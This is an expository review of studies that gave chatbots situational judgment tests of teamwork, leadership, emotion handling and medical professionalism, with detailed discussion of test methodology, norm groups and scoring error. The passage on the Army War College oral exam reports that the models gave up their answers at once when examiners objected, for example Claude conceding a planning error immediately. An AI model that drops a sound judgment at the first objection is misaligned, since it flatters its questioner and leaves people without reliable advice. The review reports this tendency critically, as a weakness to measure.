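With four options, four runs are enough to put every option in every position once. The tester can then count how often the model's choice changes when only the order changes. If money is limited, it is better spent on varying the order than on repeating the same one.

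### Settings and the number of runs

Chatbots choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Mittelstädt and colleagues kept the chatbots' default settings, which most users also get. Copilot offered three styles, and the researchers used "balanced" because Copilot tended not to commit to an option in the "precise" style.

Some testers set the temperature to zero so that the model nearly always repeats its answer. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against doing this just to reduce noise. Suppose a model chooses between two options on each of two items, and picks the keyed option 60% of the time on the first item and 40% on the second. At a temperature of zero it always gives its more likely answer, so it gets full marks on the first item and nothing on the second. Its average score is still 0.5, but the item scores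 now differ far more, which makes a short test less precise. If the model picked the keyed option 60% of the time on both items, setting the temperature to zero would raise its average score from 0.6 to 1 without any change in what it knows.

Repeating the test is a better way to deal with random replies, but it soon stops helping. More runs average out the randomness in the answers, but not the luck of which situations the test happens to contain. Miller works out an example with right-or-wrong items that range evenly from very easy to very hard for the model. The variance of the score (the square of its typical error) after K runs, as a fraction of the variance after one run, is

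(1 + 2/K) ÷ 3

Two runs remove a third of the variance and four remove half. Ten remove 60%, and even an unlimited number would remove only 67%.

Many models are more consistent than those in the example, so extra runs add even less. Didenko and colleagues ran each dilemma at least 30 times at a temperature of zero, and the typical model gave the same answer about 99.5% of the time. Thirty runs of 225 dilemmas produce 6,750 answers, but these contain roughly as much information as 225 independent ones. Treating them as 6,750 independent answers would make the margin of error about 5.5 times too small. Milder versions of such mistakes seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

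The chatbots that took the teamwork test at default settings varied more. Mittelstädt and colleagues measured the agreement between a chatbot's ten runs with kappa, a statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa ranged from .93 for Claude down to .75 for Gemini. In a few cases, Gemini and You.com named the same option as best in one run and worst in another.

### Language

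The chatbots, the experts and the human takers all worked with the German text. That is the right choice when the norms are German, because scores on the English translation have no norm group to be compared with. Freudenstein and colleagues tried the translation on only 20 Americans, who picked just the best option in each situation, and there is no evidence yet of what scores on it predict.

The language of the test can also change how much a model is affected by the order of the options. In tests by Li and colleagues, when GPT-5.2 was asked to reason step by step, the gap between favourable and unfavourable option positions was 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese. A tester who never shuffled the options might mistake the effect of their order for a cultural difference in judgment.

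Shao and colleagues gave each model their questionnaires five times in Chinese and five times in English. The answers were highly repeatable within a language, most of all for GPT-5.4 and its smaller version, and less so for Kimi-K2. Switching the language changed the answers more than repeating the run did. A program trained on four runs could tell which of the nine models had produced the fifth from its answers about 80% of the time. When trained only on English runs, it could still identify the model behind up to 78% of the Chinese runs, compared with 11% for guessing.

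These were self-report questionnaires, so language may have a larger or smaller effect on a judgment test. The repeatability is high compared with that of people, whose scores correlate at .61 on average when they take a judgment test twice, but a model can give the same bad answer every time.

### Refusals and double answers

Models sometimes decline to answer, return nothing, or write something that the tester can't match to an option. In the study by Shao and colleagues, 17% of the English items and 9% of the Chinese ones still had no usable answer after five attempts. Kimi-K2 left 34% of the English items and 6% of the Chinese ones unanswered. Many of the items were about the taker's feelings or loyalties, which a model may treat as not applying to it.

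A judgment test asks about a situation instead, and models answer more readily. Didenko and colleagues lost less than 3% of the answers in any condition, mostly to blank or unreadable replies. But the losses were concentrated. Four models gave no usable answer to certain dilemmas in any run, so part of the test was missing for those models.

How the tester scores unanswered situations can decide the result. Suppose a model answers 10 of the 12 teamwork situations and earns 16 points. If the tester counts the other two as zero, the score stays at 16, a little over half a standard deviation above the average of the people who took the test. If the tester leaves them out and scales the result up to 12 situations, the score becomes 19.2, about one and a half standard deviations above that average. Scaling inflates the score of a model that skips the hard situations. A report should give both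 scores and list the unanswered situations.

Testers should also be open about retries. Shao and colleagues kept the first usable answer out of five attempts, so a model that refused four times and then answered looks the same in the final data as one that answered at once. This is a sensible way to get complete data if the tester also records what happened on the first attempt.

### From a score to a position among people

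The norm group in the study by Mittelstädt and colleagues was 276 applicants for pilot training, who averaged 14.2 points with a standard deviation of 3.27. To place a chatbot among them, subtract their average from its score and divide by their standard deviation. For Claude:

(19.4 − 14.2) ÷ 3.27 = 1.59

If the applicants' scores followed a bell curve, 94% of them would be below that point.

| Chatbot | Average of ten runs | Standard deviation between runs | Standard deviations from applicants' average | Percentile on a bell curve |
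|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.4 | 0.66 | +1.59 | 94 |
| Copilot | 17.5 | 1.36 | +1.01 | 84 |
| You.com | 16.8 | 1.40 | +0.80 | 79 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | 14.5 | 0.81 | +0.09 | 54 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 13.9 | 1.14 | -0.09 | 46 |

The applicants' scores did not follow a bell curve, so the last column is only a rough guide. A tester who has the individual scores should instead count how many people scored below the model. Mittelstädt and colleagues used statistical tests that do not assume a bell curve and found that Claude, Copilot and You.com scored significantly higher than the applicants, while ChatGPT and Gemini did not differ significantly.

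### How much error a score contains

Twelve situations make a short test, and a person's score on it is imprecise. Its reliability in people, the share of the variation in scores that is not error, was between .44 and .67. The typical error of one person's score is the standard deviation times the square root of one minus the reliability:

3.27 × √(1 − 0.67) = 1.9 points

3.27 × √(1 − 0.44) = 2.4 points

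For an applicant who scored 19, the 95% margin of error would run from about 15 to 23 at the higher reliability and from about 14 to 24 at the lower. The wider range includes the average applicant's score. Freudenstein and colleagues therefore advise care in interpreting any individual's score.

The standard deviation of 0.66 across Claude's ten runs measures how much one model's answers vary when it is given the same 12 situations again, whereas the applicants' 3.27 measures how much people differ from one another. It would therefore be meaningless to divide Claude's lead of 5.2 points by 0.66 and conclude that it scored almost eight standard deviations above the applicants. Ten runs are more like one person taking the same test ten times with no memory of it than like ten people, but the study's significance tests treat each run as a separate taker. They are good evidence that Claude's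 lead on these 12 situations was not due to luck in its replies, but they don't show how it would do on 12 others.

The item results allow a rough estimate of that. Claude got full marks in every run on five of the 12 situations and no points on one. If the 12 situations are a random sample of what teams encounter, this unevenness gives the total score a standard error of about 2.2 points, compared with 0.2 points from the randomness of ten runs. A person's score has a similar error, also because the test is short. Adding situations would reduce this error, but adding runs would not. Different situations might raise or lower people's scores too, so Claude's lead over people could vary less than its score.

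### What the chatbots got wrong

A total score also doesn't show which mistakes a model makes. Across all five chatbots, 70% of the choices matched the key, 19% were the experts' next best choice, 10% were the one after that, and 1% were complete reversals. The applicants' choices had a similar distribution. The same choices tended to be hard for both the chatbots and the applicants, with a moderate correlation of .46.

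One of the exceptions is situation 9, in which a team is setting objectives for each of its members. The options include objectives that are "positive, clearly defined and easily verifiable", objectives that are "specific, challenging and agreed upon by the whole team", and two milder alternatives. In 50 runs, no chatbot chose the answer keyed as best, which 59% of the applicants chose, but all the chatbots identified the worst option every time.

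Because the key is not public, outsiders cannot judge whether the chatbots' answer was a real mistake or about as good as the keyed one. Five products from several companies got the same choice wrong every time, which suggests a shared cause, perhaps in the text about setting goals that they were all trained on. A tester who ran only one chatbot might have dismissed the result as a quirk of that model.

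The chatbots also had trouble with situations about personal problems at work. In situation 1, the test taker is under personal stress and a colleague offers help. In situation 4, a colleague has the problems. Claude and ChatGPT never identified the keyed worst option in either situation, while 69% of the applicants did in situation 1 and 59% in situation 4. But in situation 2, where colleagues are struggling with a task the test taker knows well, the chatbots chose the keyed best option in 90% of the runs, while only 26% of the applicants chose it.

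Mittelstädt and colleagues also had each chatbot rate every option ten times on a scale from 1 to 10, and averaged the ratings. The averages correlated with the experts' ratings at between .78 (Gemini) and .87 (Claude), and with one another at between .81 and .98. Most of the chatbots agreed more closely with each other than with the experts. The highest correlation, .98, was between Copilot and ChatGPT, which both ran on versions of GPT-4. Agreement among several chatbots is therefore much weaker support for an option than agreement among the same number of independent human advisers.

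### Choosing the people to compare with

The meaning of a percentile depends on who is in the norm group. The 276 applicants in this study were 18 to 29 years old, with an average age of 21.5, and 239 of them were men. They all wanted to become pilots, so they had good reason to do their best. Mittelstädt and colleagues expected such a group to score higher than the general population, which would make the comparison harder for the chatbots. But few of the applicants can have had much experience of working in a team or leading one. Claude's 94th percentile is its rank among these ambitious young people, and the study does not show how it would rank among experienced team leaders.

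A select group also tends to have a narrow range of scores, which exaggerates a model's lead when the tester converts it into standard deviations. If a broader group had the same average but a standard deviation of 4.5, Claude's lead of 5.2 points would be 1.16 standard deviations, which would put Claude at about the 88th percentile.

Human scores collected since ChatGPT came out in November 2022 may also partly reflect chatbot answers. The pilot applicants' scores were probably collected before then, because Goerke and Maier's *Analysis of a situational judgment test for teamwork as a preselection tool*, published in June 2022, reported on 276 pilot applicants who took this same test at the same research centre and were apparently the same people. Goerke and Maier also found that the test helped predict how observers rated the applicants in a later round of selection exercises, and that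 it contributed more to the prediction than cognitive tests or personality scales did.

So far there is little sign that chatbots have raised average scores. *Anything you can do, I can do* (Harwood, Roulin and Iqbal, 2024) compared scores from before and after ChatGPT's release on a judgment test taken by 107,805 real applicants to professional programmes. Scores rose only when the analysis adjusted for answer length, and then only slightly. In an experiment with 138 people, those told to use ChatGPT scored only slightly higher than the rest. A popular program for detecting AI-written text did not help in either study, because it missed much of the chatbot's writing and wrongly flagged many honest answers. *Testing After ChatGPT* (Dabdoub and Pool, 2026) found practically negligible changes in job applicants' scores on two cognitive tests and a personality test.

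Both results are about averages, which can hide a minority of assisted applicants. Suppose that 5% of the people in a norm group like the pilot applicants had secretly used Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the teamwork test. The group's average would rise by about a quarter of a point, a change that few researchers would notice. But if half of the assisted applicants scored above 19.4, they would make up roughly a third of everyone above that mark. At the top of the scale, a tester would then be comparing a new model's score with many scores achieved with a chatbot's help. The simplest protection is to use norms from before November 2022 or from supervised sittings where nobody could consult a chatbot.

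## What models have scored on leadership and related tests

The most direct evidence about a model's leadership judgment is a single run from September 2025, in which Stehlík gave the Leadership Judgement Indicator to ChatGPT-5 in "thinking" mode. He concluded that the model's leadership judgment was not bad but not exceptional.

The test gives two scores for each of its four decision styles (decide alone, consult first, seek agreement, delegate). The preference score reflects how highly the taker rates the style in general, and the adequacy score reflects how well those ratings fit the situations, according to the theory behind the test. A manager who rates "consult first" as a good approach in every scenario will have a high preference score for consultation. She will earn adequacy points wherever the theory recommends consulting, but lose them in an emergency that calls for a quick decision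 and in cases where capable staff could decide for themselves.

ChatGPT-5 seemed to lean towards consultation. Stehlík also suspected that it had a blind spot for situations where a group should share ownership of a decision and responsibility for the result. His charts compare the model with the norm group on each style but omit the overall adequacy score, which would best support his general verdict. The eight scores come from one run, so one or two could easily look unusual by chance. Stehlík calls his study a small experiment with obvious limitations.

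### Management tasks without an answer key

Other researchers have given models tasks that are more like a manager's daily work. The model writes or speaks its answer instead of judging response options, so these are not situational judgment tests. The results depend heavily on who grades the answers.

Drożdżyńska and Kucharski (2025), in *Assessing LLM's Through Scenario-Based Soft Skills Tasks for Managers*, wrote ten conflicts between a manager and an employee. In one, the manager has to conduct a performance review with Emily, who asks for a raise, citing her past achievements, but has lately been sarcastic with clients and becomes defensive when criticized. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku listed the points that would make the conversation succeed or fail and what the manager would have to achieve, but did not hold the conversation themselves.

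The two researchers, from the University of Szczecin in Poland, rated the answers from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good) in seven categories, such as empathy, feedback and attention to the details of the case. Most ratings were between 2 and 4. The researchers concluded that all three models had a solid understanding of the conflicts. That seems generous, since a 3 on their scale means an answer that identifies the main aspects but lacks depth or doesn't fully fit the case. Claude had the highest average in six of the seven categories, but no difference between any two models was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

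Drożdżyńska and Kucharski then had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, grade the same answers. It gave higher ratings than the researchers had in every category, mostly between 3 and 5, and for structure it gave each model the same score on all ten conflicts. Its ratings correlated significantly with the researchers' only for empathy, at .54. Switching from human graders to a model could therefore raise a model's score even if its answers stayed the same. The study had no human test takers, so it can't show whether a manager would have done better.

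Singh, Schulte im Walde and Keplinger (2025), in *Inclusive Leadership in the Age of AI*, compared models with real leaders. They recruited 253 people who supervised at least two others and averaged about seven years of leadership experience. Roughly half were lower-level managers. A scripted chatbot taught them about inclusion, meaning that everyone in a team feels respected and able to take part. Each working morning for two weeks, it asked them to write a concrete plan for being inclusive. A typical plan might be to praise a certain team member's technical work at that day's meeting.

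Seven models, including GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-R1, received the same training script and three example plans. The prompt also assigned the model the role of one of the leaders, for example a 32-year-old Hispanic man in a lower-level management job. Each model wrote 1,012 plans, one per leader for each of four aspects of inclusion.

The leaders' plans averaged 19 words, while the seven models' averages ranged from about 70 to 412. All seven models' plans were also much harder to read, as measured by a standard readability formula. Singh and colleagues took the leaders' short, active sentences as a sign that the leaders were more attuned to real planning and to their teams.

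Raters were often impressed by the models' plans, though. The researchers asked 300 people in leadership positions to pick the best and worst of eight plans on qualities such as accuracy, usefulness, empathy and comprehensiveness, without telling them who had written each plan. Gemini 2.0 Flash received the most "best" ratings. Llama 3.3 came first for empathy, ahead of the human leaders.

Gemini 2.0 Flash also wrote 412 words on average, about 22 times as many as the leaders. A one-sentence plan was unlikely to score well on comprehensiveness, and the raters, who used chatbots every day, could probably guess that the long plans came from a model. The leaders were also writing for themselves about teams they knew, so they had no reason to explain their plans to a stranger. A better criterion would be whether team members felt more included afterwards, but the ratings covered only the text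 of the plans.

The hardest of these tasks was the oral exam that the US Army War College, which educates senior officers, gives its students at the end of their core courses. In *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?*, Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton (2026) describe how three faculty panels gave the exam to ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.2 in spoken conversation in February and March 2026. The examiners chose two or three questions from that year's official list, then asked any follow-ups they liked. They graded each model on strategic thinking, communication and how well it combined ideas from different courses. The models received no course materials.

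All four models passed. On the college's scale, where the top grade is worth 4.33 points, Claude averaged 3.98 (an A), ChatGPT and Grok 3.38 (a B+), and Gemini 3.28 (a B+). The difference between Claude and the others was statistically significant, but each average includes only 13 to 16 grades for separate categories. Only eight examiners gave the grades, so the grades were not independent of one another, and the significance test probably makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

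Six of the eight examiners judged the models' overall performance to be average or better compared with graduating students, but no students took the exam under the same conditions. The examiners knew they were talking to machines, and their judgments were not always consistent. One gave grades in the A range but predicted below-average to failing grades in a survey afterwards. Some of the models' exams lasted only 15 minutes, while a student's typically lasts an hour.

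The exam is about strategy, and much of it has little to do with leading people. One question was about the culture of military organizations, but others were about threats to national security and American strategy in the Western Hemisphere. Boyce and colleagues say that it tests students' grasp of strategic frameworks, not independent decisions with serious consequences.

When an examiner's follow-up questions challenged an answer, the models tended to give in at once instead of defending it. Claude, challenged on a planning error, immediately agreed that the examiner was right. Students under pressure sometimes do this too, and the examiner may be right. A multiple-choice situational judgment test would miss this tendency because nobody objects to the taker's answers, so it can't distinguish a model that would stand by a good decision from one that would drop it at the first objection.

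Several newer benchmarks involve managers but provide no leadership score that can be compared with people's. *ManagerBench* (2025) is closest in format to a situational judgment test, with multiple-choice decisions in management settings. But it measures how models trade off safety against getting the job done, so its scores are weak evidence of skill in leading a team. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) had 16 practising managers check the model that graded the answers, but the managers did not take the test themselves. *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (2026) uses models to judge workplace emails written by people, written by other models, and written by people but edited by a model.

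Business simulations have similar gaps. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026) leaves the comparison with people to future work, and in *Seeing Is Not Deciding* (2026), two of the paper's authors checked part of the answer key themselves.

### Handling emotions at work

Tests of emotional intelligence are further from leadership, but they have answer keys and human scores for comparison, and models have done very well on them. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five such tests to ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1, Copilot 365, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3. Each model took every test ten times, in separate conversations, in December 2024 and January 2025. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the people in the tests' original validation studies.

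Later in the project, Schlegel and colleagues gave the same tests, two of them shortened, to American and British adults, who were in their late thirties on average.

| Test | Six models | Original human sample | Later adult sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managing other people's emotions at work | 75% | 45% | 54% |
| Regulating one's own emotions at work | 86% | 56% | 54% |
| Managing emotions at work and in private life | 78% | 52% | 69% (short version) |
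| Understanding emotions | 78% | 60% | 63% (short version) |
| Recognizing mixed emotions | 85% | 67% | 68% |

The first two tests, both from the Geneva Emotional Competence Test, are the most relevant to leadership because all their scenarios take place at work. The last two mostly ask what a person in a story is feeling, so they are not situational judgment tests in the sense of asking for a choice between courses of action.

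The subtest on managing other people's emotions has 20 scenarios. In one, a colleague tells the test-taker that he is losing his job and that the test-taker will inherit his projects. He starts to cry, and the test-taker has a meeting in ten minutes. The five options include listening until the colleague calms down, at the risk of being late, and telling him that the meeting is extremely important but there may be time to talk another day.

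The subtest's options represent five ways of dealing with conflict: giving way, collaborating, compromising, competing and avoiding. The answer key comes from a theory about when each works best, and each is the right answer in exactly four of the 20 scenarios. Someone who always picked the collaborative option would therefore score 20%, no better than by guessing. The models scored 75%, so they usually recognized the right approach under the theory, including in some situations where that was avoiding the conflict or competing. DeepSeek scored highest, with 85%, and Gemini lowest, with 67%.

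The 45% for people comes from a sample of university students and staff who were about 22 years old on average. The older adults did better, with 54% and a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, so the models' lead over them was

(75 − 54) ÷ 15 = 1.4 standard deviations

That is still a large lead, though nobody selected these adults for experience of managing people.

Scores on the subtest on regulating one's own emotions need more caution, because adults scored 54%, barely above the 50% that guessing would earn on average. In one scenario, the taker has just finished an important project, and the boss complains that other projects were neglected. Two of the four options are helpful thoughts, such as remembering the client's praise, and two are unhelpful, such as deciding that the boss is always unfair. The taker picks two options and gets half a point for each helpful one.

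Adults may know more about coping with criticism than their scores indicate. Both workplace subtests use a behavioural instruction, so someone who knows that brooding is unhelpful may still honestly report that she would brood. The models received the original instructions too, but Schlegel and colleagues summarize these as telling the taker to choose the correct option. If the models looked for the correct answer while the people described their habits, some of the gap reflects the people's honesty. A fairer comparison would ask both which thoughts are most helpful.

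The effect of the comparison group is clearest on the general test of managing emotions, which asks for the most effective action and is scored against a key set by experts. The models scored 3.7 standard deviations above the original sample of 112 Australian students, but only about 0.6 above the later sample of adults. The adults took a shorter version with 18 of the 44 scenarios, which may have been easier, so the models' lead over such people could be larger than 0.6. Even so, quoting the 3.7 figure alone would be misleading.

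Schlegel and colleagues also asked ChatGPT-4 to write new versions of all five tests, and gave the old and new versions to 467 people. This is a different kind of evidence, because writing a good item requires knowing the best option and thinking of plausible wrong ones. Overall, people found the new tests about as hard as the old ones, but some tests differed greatly in difficulty between versions. On the general test of managing emotions, people scored 93% on the new version and 69% on the original, so the new version's wrong options were apparently easy to spot. On the workplace subtest about other people's emotions, they scored 49% on the new version and 54% on the original, and the two sets of scores correlated .42. ChatGPT-4 could evidently write difficult workplace items, although a correlation of .42 is low enough that the two versions may measure different things.

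### Professional conduct in medicine

Medical schools and health services use situational judgment tests to assess professional conduct, including teamwork, honesty and knowing when to involve a senior colleague. Someone who does well on them may be a good colleague, but most of the scenarios are about people near the bottom of a hierarchy.

The best human comparison comes from the Association of American Medical Colleges' PREview exam, which asks applicants to American medical schools to rate how effective each response is. In *Ethical and Professional Decision-Making Capabilities of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots*, Lin, Kurapati and colleagues (2024) gave the practice version to two early models. GPT-4 scored 7 out of 9 (92nd percentile) and GPT-3.5 scored 6 (76th percentile), while the average applicant scores 5 (56th percentile). Each point in this range is worth 16 to 20 percentile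 points, so slightly different answers could have noticeably changed GPT-4's percentile.

Cadiente and colleagues (2025) also tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Google's Bard on an AAMC situational judgment test. GPT-4 did best, but all three tended to make the same mistakes. Similarly, the six models given the emotion tests gave very similar answers.

In April 2026, Ahmed, Mansoor and colleagues gave six chatbots the official practice paper for a British exam that selects doctors for specialty training in fields such as general practice and psychiatry (*Artificial Professionalism*, 2026). They entered each of the 22 items once, in a fresh conversation, into the free versions of ChatGPT (GPT-5.3 Instant), Claude (Sonnet 4.6), Gemini (3 Flash), DeepSeek (V3.2), Grok (4.1) and Microsoft Copilot. Scores ranged from 59% for Grok to 71% for Gemini, with an average of 66%, and the differences between the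 models were not statistically significant.

The models averaged 80% on items that ask for the three most appropriate actions from a list of eight or more, but only 57% on items that ask the taker to rank four or five actions. Each kind makes up half of the items, and all six models scored higher on the first kind.

Ahmed and colleagues interpret it as a sign that models recognize broadly appropriate actions but struggle to prioritize them correctly. They also acknowledge that their marking exaggerates the difficulty, because an action earned a mark only if it was in exactly the right position. If the Marta item were marked this way, a taker who answered C, A, D, B instead of the key's A, C, D, B would get two marks out of four, despite swapping only the two best options. The real exam gives partial credit for such near misses.

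Random guessing would also score lower on the ranking items, earning about 21% of the marks compared with up to 38% on the choose-three items. The models scored well above both figures, so they clearly had some ability to prioritize. To find out how much weaker this was than their ability to pick good actions, a tester would need to mark the rankings with partial credit and compare the results with doctors' scores on the same items.

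NHS England doesn't publish the distribution of candidates' marks on the practice paper, so a score of 66% could be above or below the average doctor's. The paper and its answer key have been online since 2023, so the models may have been trained on them.

Ahmed and colleagues report that all six models got the same score on four items. Their table of item scores shows full marks for all six on two of these items, although they write that no model got full marks on any of the four. They suggest that the key may contain some nuance the models missed, but only the other two items could support that suggestion.

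Older results also don't show that models have got worse. In *Performance of ChatGPT on the Situational Judgement Test*, Borchert, Hickman and colleagues (2023) gave an early ChatGPT a different British test, which all final-year medical students took at the time. Ahmed and colleagues report that it scored 76% overall but got full marks on only 9% of the items. That is possible only if near misses earn substantial partial credit, so the same answers would have scored much lower under exact-position marking.

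### What test sellers found

Companies that sell assessments to employers have tested models too, and two of them reached apparently opposite conclusions about the same generation of models.

Arctic Shores' *ChatGPT vs Situational Judgement Tests*, apparently from September 2023, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on practice tests that job applicants can buy online. GPT-3.5 got 50% to 60% of the questions right and GPT-4 got 65% to 75%. According to information from the sellers, this put GPT-4 at or above the 70th percentile of earlier test takers. The researchers tried five styles of prompt, from the plain test instructions to asking the model to criticize and revise its own answer, but the choice of model mattered more than the prompt. On ranking questions, when GPT-4 missed the best option, it usually named the second-best, which earned partial credit.

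Korn Ferry's *Modern Assessment in the Age of Generative AI*, an undated article, describes how GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did on the company's own assessments, which include situational judgment tests, personality-style questionnaires and cognitive tests. A Korn Ferry vice president says the models "did not shine", but the article gives no scores. Its five main findings concern the questionnaires, the cognitive tests, the effect of prompts and the inconvenience of using a chatbot, and none is specifically about the situational judgment tests.

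Both companies had a commercial interest in their results. Arctic Shores doesn't offer a situational judgment test, and it sells the task-based assessments that it recommends as harder to complete with a chatbot. Korn Ferry sells the assessments that it found to be resistant. This doesn't prove either result wrong, but Arctic Shores at least published figures that others can question.

The two findings may not conflict, because the tests were different and Korn Ferry's more specific claim is that a candidate with the right mix of qualities will tend to do better than a model. If GPT-4 was at the 70th percentile, 30% of candidates scored above it, and well-suited candidates are likely to be among them. GPT-4 would get past an employer who rejects the bottom half of applicants, but might not get past one who wants only the top tenth. Both results are too old to show what an applicant's chatbot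 could do today.

### The results side by side

| Source | Test or task | Situational judgment test? | Models' result | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stehlík | Leadership decisions | Yes | ChatGPT-5, one run: not bad, not exceptional | Norms from leaders |
| Drożdżyńska and Kucharski | Conflicts with employees | No | Three models, mostly 2 to 4 out of 5 | None |
| Singh and colleagues | Plans for including team members | No | Of seven models, Gemini 2.0 Flash rated highest | 253 leaders |
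| Boyce and colleagues | Oral exam in strategy | No | Four models, averages from B+ to A | Examiners' impressions of students |
| Schlegel and colleagues | Managing others' emotions at work | Yes | Six models, 75% | 45% and 54% |
| Schlegel and colleagues | Regulating one's own emotions at work | Yes | Six models, 86% | 56% and 54% |
| Lin and colleagues | Conduct of medical school applicants | Yes | GPT-4, 92nd percentile | Norms from applicants |
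| Ahmed and colleagues | Conduct of junior doctors | Yes | Six models, 59% to 71% | None published |
| Arctic Shores | Practice tests for job applicants | Yes | GPT-4, 70th percentile or higher | Earlier takers |
| Korn Ferry | The company's own assessments | Some of them | "Did not shine", no scores | No figures |

Only Stehlík's result comes from a situational judgment test of leadership itself, and it is from one run with no overall score. Models scored above human norms on the emotion tests, the test for medical school applicants and Arctic Shores' practice tests. In the study by Mittelstädt and colleagues, three of the five chatbots that took the teamwork test also scored above human norms.

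On all of those tests, the people in the comparison were students, university staff, applicants or other adults not chosen for leadership experience. On the Leadership Judgement Indicator, the one situational judgment test with norms from leaders, the model did not stand out. Experienced leaders may be harder to beat, but this test also has a different scoring key and answer format, and a second run might have given a different result. A tester could separate these explanations by giving the workplace emotion subtests to both practising managers and a model, with the same instruction.

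## How a model can score high without judging the situation

A model can outscore most people on a judgment test without weighing up the scenarios better than they did. It may have given the average of many people's opinions, which tends to score better than those people do individually. It may have picked the options that sound best without regard to the scenario, or the test may have been in its training data. A tester can check for all of these, though averaging is hard to distinguish from good judgment.

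### Why the average answer beats most people

With a consensus key, the average answer is right by definition, and a simple calculation shows how big an advantage this can be. Suppose a test has 12 scenarios with four options each, and the taker rates all 48 options. Each person's rating of an option differs from the consensus by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The score is the average squared difference from the key, and lower is better.

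A typical person's distance is then 1.0. Some people have better luck than others, and over 48 options this gives a spread between people of

√(2 ÷ 48) = 0.20

Now suppose somebody submits the average ratings of 100 people. Most of their errors cancel, and the remaining error has a standard deviation of 1 ÷ √100 = 0.1 points. The distance is 0.1² = 0.01, which is almost five standard deviations better than the typical person's, even if none of the 100 is unusually perceptive. The average of just five people has a distance of 0.2, about four standard deviations better than the typical person's.

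The calculation assumes that people's errors follow a bell curve and are independent between people and between options, and that everyone is equally accurate. Real people differ in accuracy, so the spread between them is wider and the average answer's lead is smaller. For example, with a spread of 0.4, the average answer of 100 people would be about 2.5 standard deviations ahead. The calculation also doesn't show that any particular model gives the average answer, only that a model that did would score very high.

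Scoring against an expert key reduces the advantage if experts differ systematically from the public, because averaging does not remove that difference. The table is based on the assumption that experts vary as much around their average as members of the public do around theirs.

| Typical gap between the public's and the experts' averages | Distance of a typical member of the public | Distance of the average of 100 members of the public | Distance of a typical expert |
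|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 points | 1.25 | 0.26 | 1.00 |
| 1 point | 2.00 | 1.01 | 1.00 |

With a gap of half a point, the public's average still beats nearly every individual expert. It drops to the level of an ordinary expert only when the gap is as large as that expert's own errors. The correlation of .96 between the cadets' and the lieutenant colonels' keys suggests that the gap can be small, but a uniform shift wouldn't lower the correlation. If cadets rated every option one point higher than the lieutenant colonels did, the keys would correlate perfectly despite a gap of a full point.

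Something similar happens when test takers pick the best option. If 60% of people choose the option the scoring key marks as best on every item, a test taker who always picks the most popular answer scores 100%, while the average person scores 60%.

Agreeing with a sound consensus seems to be a kind of knowledge. The pooled opinion of experienced managers is often the best guide available, and a manager who could consult it before every difficult conversation would probably make fewer mistakes. But a percentile among individuals is then the wrong way to describe the model's score, because it compares a pooled opinion with individual people's answers. Comparing the model with the pooled answers of five or ten experienced leaders would be fairer. A consensus is also of little use in situations that few people have faced.

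A tester who has people's individual answers can check for averaging item by item. A model that gives the average opinion should do well where the popular answer matches the key and badly where it doesn't. The five chatbots that took the teamwork test did not follow this pattern closely. They always got the question about the best way to set objectives wrong, though most applicants got it right. They usually got the question about how to treat colleagues struggling with a task right, though most applicants got it wrong. So the chatbots were not reproducing the average opinion of the applicants, who were young would-be pilots, but they may still have been reproducing the average of what people have written about teamwork.

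### Solving items without the scenario

In *How "Situational" Is Judgment in Situational Judgment Tests?* (2015), Krumm, Lievens and colleagues removed the scenarios from a popular commercial test of teamwork with 35 items and four options per item. They randomly assigned 436 students and working adults to take either the complete test or a version with just the options and a question such as what they would do.

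People who read the scenarios got 20.64 items right on average, and people who did not got 17.67. Guessing would earn 8.75. Without any scenarios, then, people kept three quarters of their lead over guessing:

(17.67 − 8.75) ÷ (20.64 − 8.75) = 0.75

Having the scenario made no statistically significant difference for 16 of the 35 items, or for 25 after correcting for multiple comparisons. These counts somewhat overstate how little the scenarios mattered, because a small real difference can easily fail to reach significance.

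Krumm and colleagues then ran the same comparison with 552 pilots, using ten items each from tests of flying decisions, teamwork and integrity. The pilots solved 19.7 of the 30 items with scenarios and 16.5 without. The researchers had expected flying decisions to depend much more on the scenario, but found no significant difference between the kinds of test. The options can reveal much of the scenario. In one item from the flying test, an aircraft loses its electrical supply at night, and the options include declaring an emergency, switching off particular systems and heading for a particular airport, so a pilot who reads only the options can guess most of the problem.

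To find out how people choose the right option without seeing the scenario, the researchers asked 40 others to think aloud while answering teamwork items this way. When people relied on what generally makes a team effective, they were right 63% of the time, compared with 42% otherwise. Comparing the options with one another did not help significantly.

*Removing situation descriptions from situational judgment test items* (Schäpers, Lievens and colleagues, 2019) reports the most relevant experiment, which gave a leadership test to 279 people, nearly all with at least six months' experience of leading others. The test has 17 scenarios, each with four possible reactions. People rate how effective each reaction would be, and they score higher the closer their ratings are to experts' ratings. Removing the written scenarios lowered scores by 0.53 standard deviations, which puts the average person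 without scenarios at about the 30th percentile of those who had read them. Removing video scenarios had the same effect. For about half of the items, the scenario made no significant difference.

How much scores fall when the scenarios are removed depends on the test. In *The role of situations in situational judgment tests*, Schäpers, Mussel and colleagues (2019) gave adults tests without the scenarios. Scores fell by 0.54 standard deviations on the teamwork test that the five chatbots later took, by 0.18 on a test of personal initiative, and by 0.88 on a test of team roles, which has longer and more detailed scenarios. Rewriting the options so that they no longer referred to a missing scenario made little difference.

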